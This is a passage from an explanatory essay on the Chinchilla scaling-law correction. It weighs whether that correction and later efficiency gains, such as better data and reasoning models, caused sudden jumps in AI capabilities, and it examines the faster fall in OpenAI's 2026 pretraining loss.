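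They then trained a 160-million-parameter model on various amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was about the same for every amount of text, but it grew with the amount of text under the gradual schedule that Kumar and colleagues had used. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues conclude that the earlier study mostly measured an effect of the learning rate. They also found that averaging the parameters of several versions of a model reduces the damage.

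This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that heavy pretraining makes quantisation useless. The amount of text may still have a smaller effect, since the damage still grew, though slowly, in a 70-million-parameter model under the alternative schedule. The problems that overtraining causes after pretraining thus seem to depend a good deal on how a developer trains, fine-tunes and compresses the model.

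### Did overtraining undo the 2022 gain?

If we count only training compute, overtraining cancelled much of the saving from the Chinchilla correction. Training Gopher took about twice the compute needed to reach its loss because the model was too large. Training Llama 3-70B took about 1.7 times the compute needed to reach its loss because the model was small, and for Llama 3-8B the ratio was probably more than five.

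Training with too many parameters or too many tokens raises the compute needed to reach a given loss, but extra parameters also make the model take more compute to run, whereas extra tokens allow a smaller model that takes less. If Meta had tried to reach Llama 3-70B's loss at Gopher's ratio of 1.1 tokens per parameter, it would have needed, by the corrected formula, a model with about a trillion parameters and 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, 12 percent more than Llama 3-70B took. That model would then have required about 15 times as many operations for every token it processed.

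Developers therefore traded some or all of the 2022 gain for cheaper inference. They gave up almost nothing with Llama 3.1-405B, which used about 7 percent more compute than it needed, but the whole gain or more with the smallest models. Developers can choose again for each new model, so one that wants the lowest loss for its training budget and expects the model to get little use can still train close to the compute-optimal ratio.

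## Did the correction cause a jump in AI capabilities?

Developers who adopted the Chinchilla correction got better models, but nobody has identified a sudden jump in AI capabilities across the industry in 2022. Training budgets were growing so quickly that a twofold efficiency gain equaled only about half a year of ordinary growth. Developers also adopted the correction over more than a year, as each trained its next large model. The available statistics are too coarse to rule out a small jump.

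### Chinchilla's exam score

The best evidence for a jump is Chinchilla's score on the MMLU exam questions. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with predictions that 73 forecasters had made in 2021. On average, the forecasters expected the best score to be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in March 2022, so it passed the 2023 forecast fifteen months early.

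But Gopher, trained with the old ratio, had already scored 60.0 percent in December 2021, above the forecast for June 2022. The forecasters were therefore underestimating progress before the correction, and their error grew afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023, 23 points above the forecast for that June. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher was 7.6 points, about a third of that error.

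PaLM appeared about a week after the Chinchilla paper and reached a similar score with the old ratio and much more compute.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 | 67.6% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 69.3% |

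PaLM used about four times as much compute as Chinchilla and scored 1.7 points higher. The best published score would have approached 70 percent that spring even without the correction.

PaLM's results give a rough estimate of how much extra compute Gopher would have needed to match Chinchilla. PaLM used five times Gopher's compute and scored 9.3 points higher. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain over Gopher is equivalent to a compute increase of about 3.7 times, near the top of the range of two to four that the loss formulas give for Gopher. This figure could easily be too high or too low, because PaLM also differed from Gopher in its training data and design, and part of Chinchilla's lead probably came from its newer optimizer.

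### Months of ordinary progress

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, so a developer who had missed the correction could soon make up for the lost efficiency by using more chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls such gains "compute multipliers" in a 2025 essay, which Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He says the leading companies regularly find many of them, most often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. The table converts these sizes, and a gain of 4x, into months of ordinary progress.

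| Gain | Equivalent growth in compute | Equivalent growth in compute and efficiency together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 2 | 5.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 11 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 | 18 months | 11 months |

In the middle column, compute is assumed to grow 4.5-fold a year. The last column adds the efficiency trend from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, about 2.8-fold a year. That trend already includes the effect of improvements like the Chinchilla correction.

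With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla correction was a medium-sized efficiency gain for most developers. Amodei guessed that all such gains together came to about fourfold a year. A developer could reach that with eight 1.2-fold gains, or with one twofold gain and four 1.2-fold gains. A year with a Chinchilla-sized gain could therefore look much like a year without one.

DeepMind's models improved suddenly, since it published Gopher and Chinchilla less than four months apart. The rest of the industry improved more gradually, and Falcon-180B appeared seventeen months after the Chinchilla paper. If the largest training budgets grew 4.5-fold a year, they would have grown about eightfold in those seventeen months, which makes a twofold gain spread over the same period hard to see. Because DeepMind published its findings, it could not keep the advantage to itself for long.

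### Could the statistics show a jump?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* tests for a change in the rate of progress by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. The cutoffs ranged only from 2016 to 2020, so the test could not have detected a change in 2022.

A later cutoff might not have helped much, because the underlying rate is so uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for how long the compute requirement takes to halve runs from 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency might grow anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold in a year. An extra twofold gain in 2022 would fit within that range.

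Statistics can detect a larger or longer-lasting change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and that length began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models. But Epoch AI compared two periods of about two years each, so its data include little from before the Chinchilla paper and provide almost no evidence about whether the pace of progress changed in early 2022.

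Even the 2024 acceleration had several possible causes. In a separate analysis of four capability measures, Epoch AI notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and written reasoning within the same few months. The one measure that showed no acceleration came from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

### A few large improvements or many small ones?

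Amodei describes a steady supply of improvements of all sizes. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most of the measured progress to two changes whose gains grow with compute, the switches from LSTMs to transformers and from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. According to Forethought's summary of their work, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and the compute requirement would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. In their experiments, combining small improvements also produced less than their separate gains suggested.

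The gain from the Chinchilla correction depends on the baseline. Forethought puts the gain from switching scaling rules at about tenfold or more for the largest runs, which is almost a quarter of the 21,400-fold total on a logarithmic scale. For developers who had never followed the 2020 rule exactly, the gain was closer to twofold, or less than a tenth of the total. The transformer is therefore much better evidence than the Chinchilla correction that progress came mainly from a few large steps.

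Byrnes agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that few changes mattered, and estimates that other improvements to the core learning method have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes thinks Amodei's fourfold rate is far too high, and takes it to imply a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years of work on transformers.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' maximum speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, they might record a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, even though the company is only using its chips as well as it did before. Multiplying that 1.5 by the growth in chips would overstate progress. Byrnes also suggests that Amodei may include better training data and methods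 for handling long passages of text, which are real improvements of another kind.

Amodei knows about unpublished improvements, whereas Byrnes relies heavily on work by Gundlach and colleagues that covers public methods only up to mid-2023. Leading developers now publish much less about training than DeepMind did in 2022. Byrnes's estimate could therefore be too low for later years and still be right for the years around Chinchilla.

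Gains from better training data make the idea of two dominant steps less convincing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on many of these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better model designs and training settings improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

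The data gain alone averaged 1.5-fold a year. It came from larger collections of web pages and better methods of extracting and filtering them. GPT-2's training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers of open datasets were training separate models to predict which pages would improve a language model.

Patel and Han could not have measured the main benefit of the Chinchilla correction, because their runs were too small. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from switching scaling rules is about 1 percent, according to the formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han also caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn more from poorer text. They think the main value of better model designs was to make much larger training runs workable. Their result is good evidence that data mattered a great deal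 for small models, but it doesn't show whether data or the Chinchilla correction mattered more for the largest ones.

How often a company measures its progress also affects the dispute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a company that trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and another the next year with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tested the new methods at the first year's budget, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Measuring at the larger budget exaggerates the improvement by only about a third.

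Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods in roughly this way, which would keep the distortion much smaller than in a comparison with LSTMs.

### Gains that grow until someone finds them

Forethought offers another reason why a large improvement might not cause a jump. If a method's advantage grows with compute, it is barely detectable in small experiments but obvious in large ones, so researchers are likely to find the method when it starts to matter and before its advantage becomes enormous. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so easily at 2026 budgets that researchers could hardly miss it.

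A mistake is easier to find when correcting it brings a larger gain. The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern fairly well, since the gain was small at 10²¹ FLOP and about twofold or more at Gopher's budget. But somebody also had to question the existing rule. OpenAI could have afforded to find the error in 2020, yet developers kept training oversized models for two years.

A longer delay could have made the eventual improvement much larger. Suppose developers had kept training every model on 300 billion tokens until budgets reached 10²⁵ FLOP, about two years after Chinchilla at 4.5-fold growth a year. Their models would have had about 5.6 trillion parameters. By the corrected formula, switching to the best ratio of tokens to parameters would then have given a 13-fold gain in compute efficiency, equal to about 21 months of growth in compute.

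Developers might not have kept to 300 billion tokens for that long. Google had already trained PaLM on far more, which limited the possible gain to 1.7-fold. A late correction would have caused a large jump only if developers had kept following bad advice as it wasted more and more compute.

### What could make another improvement different?

A single tenfold gain would equal about 18 months of growth in compute, so one developer could use it to get well ahead. Amodei says companies occasionally find gains of this size, but he does not name any in the passage Byrnes quotes.

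Even smaller gains could matter more if kept secret. If DeepMind had kept its result private, it could have had roughly a twofold advantage over competitors until they found the error themselves. A company could also accumulate several private improvements and reveal them together. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports such a case. The AI company says that compounding improvements over time made its training method more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. It reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. That was around half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it cost about half a million dollars. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute.

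An advantage like Magic's would look like a sudden jump to outsiders even if no single improvement was large. The comparison with DeepSeek probably reflects more than the quality of the training method. If DeepSeek overtrained its model, a competitor could match its loss using less training compute, even without a better method.

Reasoning models may show how a method spreads when its inventor does not publish the details. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of forum posts, the pseudonymous blogger argues that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models similarly doubled only in late 2025. On this account, each company gained once from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. METR instead attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems helping with research. The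 data for individual companies are too sparse to decide between the two explanations.

An improvement that works on finished models could spread much faster than the Chinchilla correction, because a developer could apply it to its best model within weeks instead of waiting for the next pretraining run. Reinforcement learning for reasoning partly fits this description, but developers now spend heavily on it as well as on pretraining.

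### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 contain a much sharper break than any that researchers have linked to Chinchilla. Cotra and Denain of METR place the break in February 2026 and estimate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since then. At that rate, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous four years. METR also gives a range of four to ten for this factor, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

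Progress was also uneven during the slow period. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began falling again with GPT-5.3, and the model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

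Public comments about OpenAI attribute this fall to many changes rather than one. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another page of forum posts, a pseudonymous user attributes it to a backlog. The user says OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The user also cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The user treats the backlog as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one, but does not claim that it is definitely true.

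A backlog of this kind could produce a large jump without any large discovery. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year and compute 4.5-fold, a developer that waits two years and then applies all the gains in one run gets about 8 times the efficiency and 20 times the compute, so its effective compute rises 160-fold at once. Developers also needed new training runs to apply the Chinchilla correction, but they started those runs at different times and most had only one such correction to apply.

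OpenAI's figures do not show how much of the fall came from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of using more compute from that of using it better. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the way loss was measured could have produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test code is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4.

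Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic's models in December 2026. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That supports the idea that some of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

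Neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's shows a matching break in early 2026. In a research note summarised by Techkoll, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning at length. OpenAI's models could have improved at this while their pretraining loss did not improve, which would have kept their benchmark scores rising before 2026. The note is preliminary and the explanation is a hypothesis. If it is right, progress in one part of training can hide a slowdown or a jump in another, and a twofold gain in pretraining efficiency would be especially hard to detect in benchmark scores.
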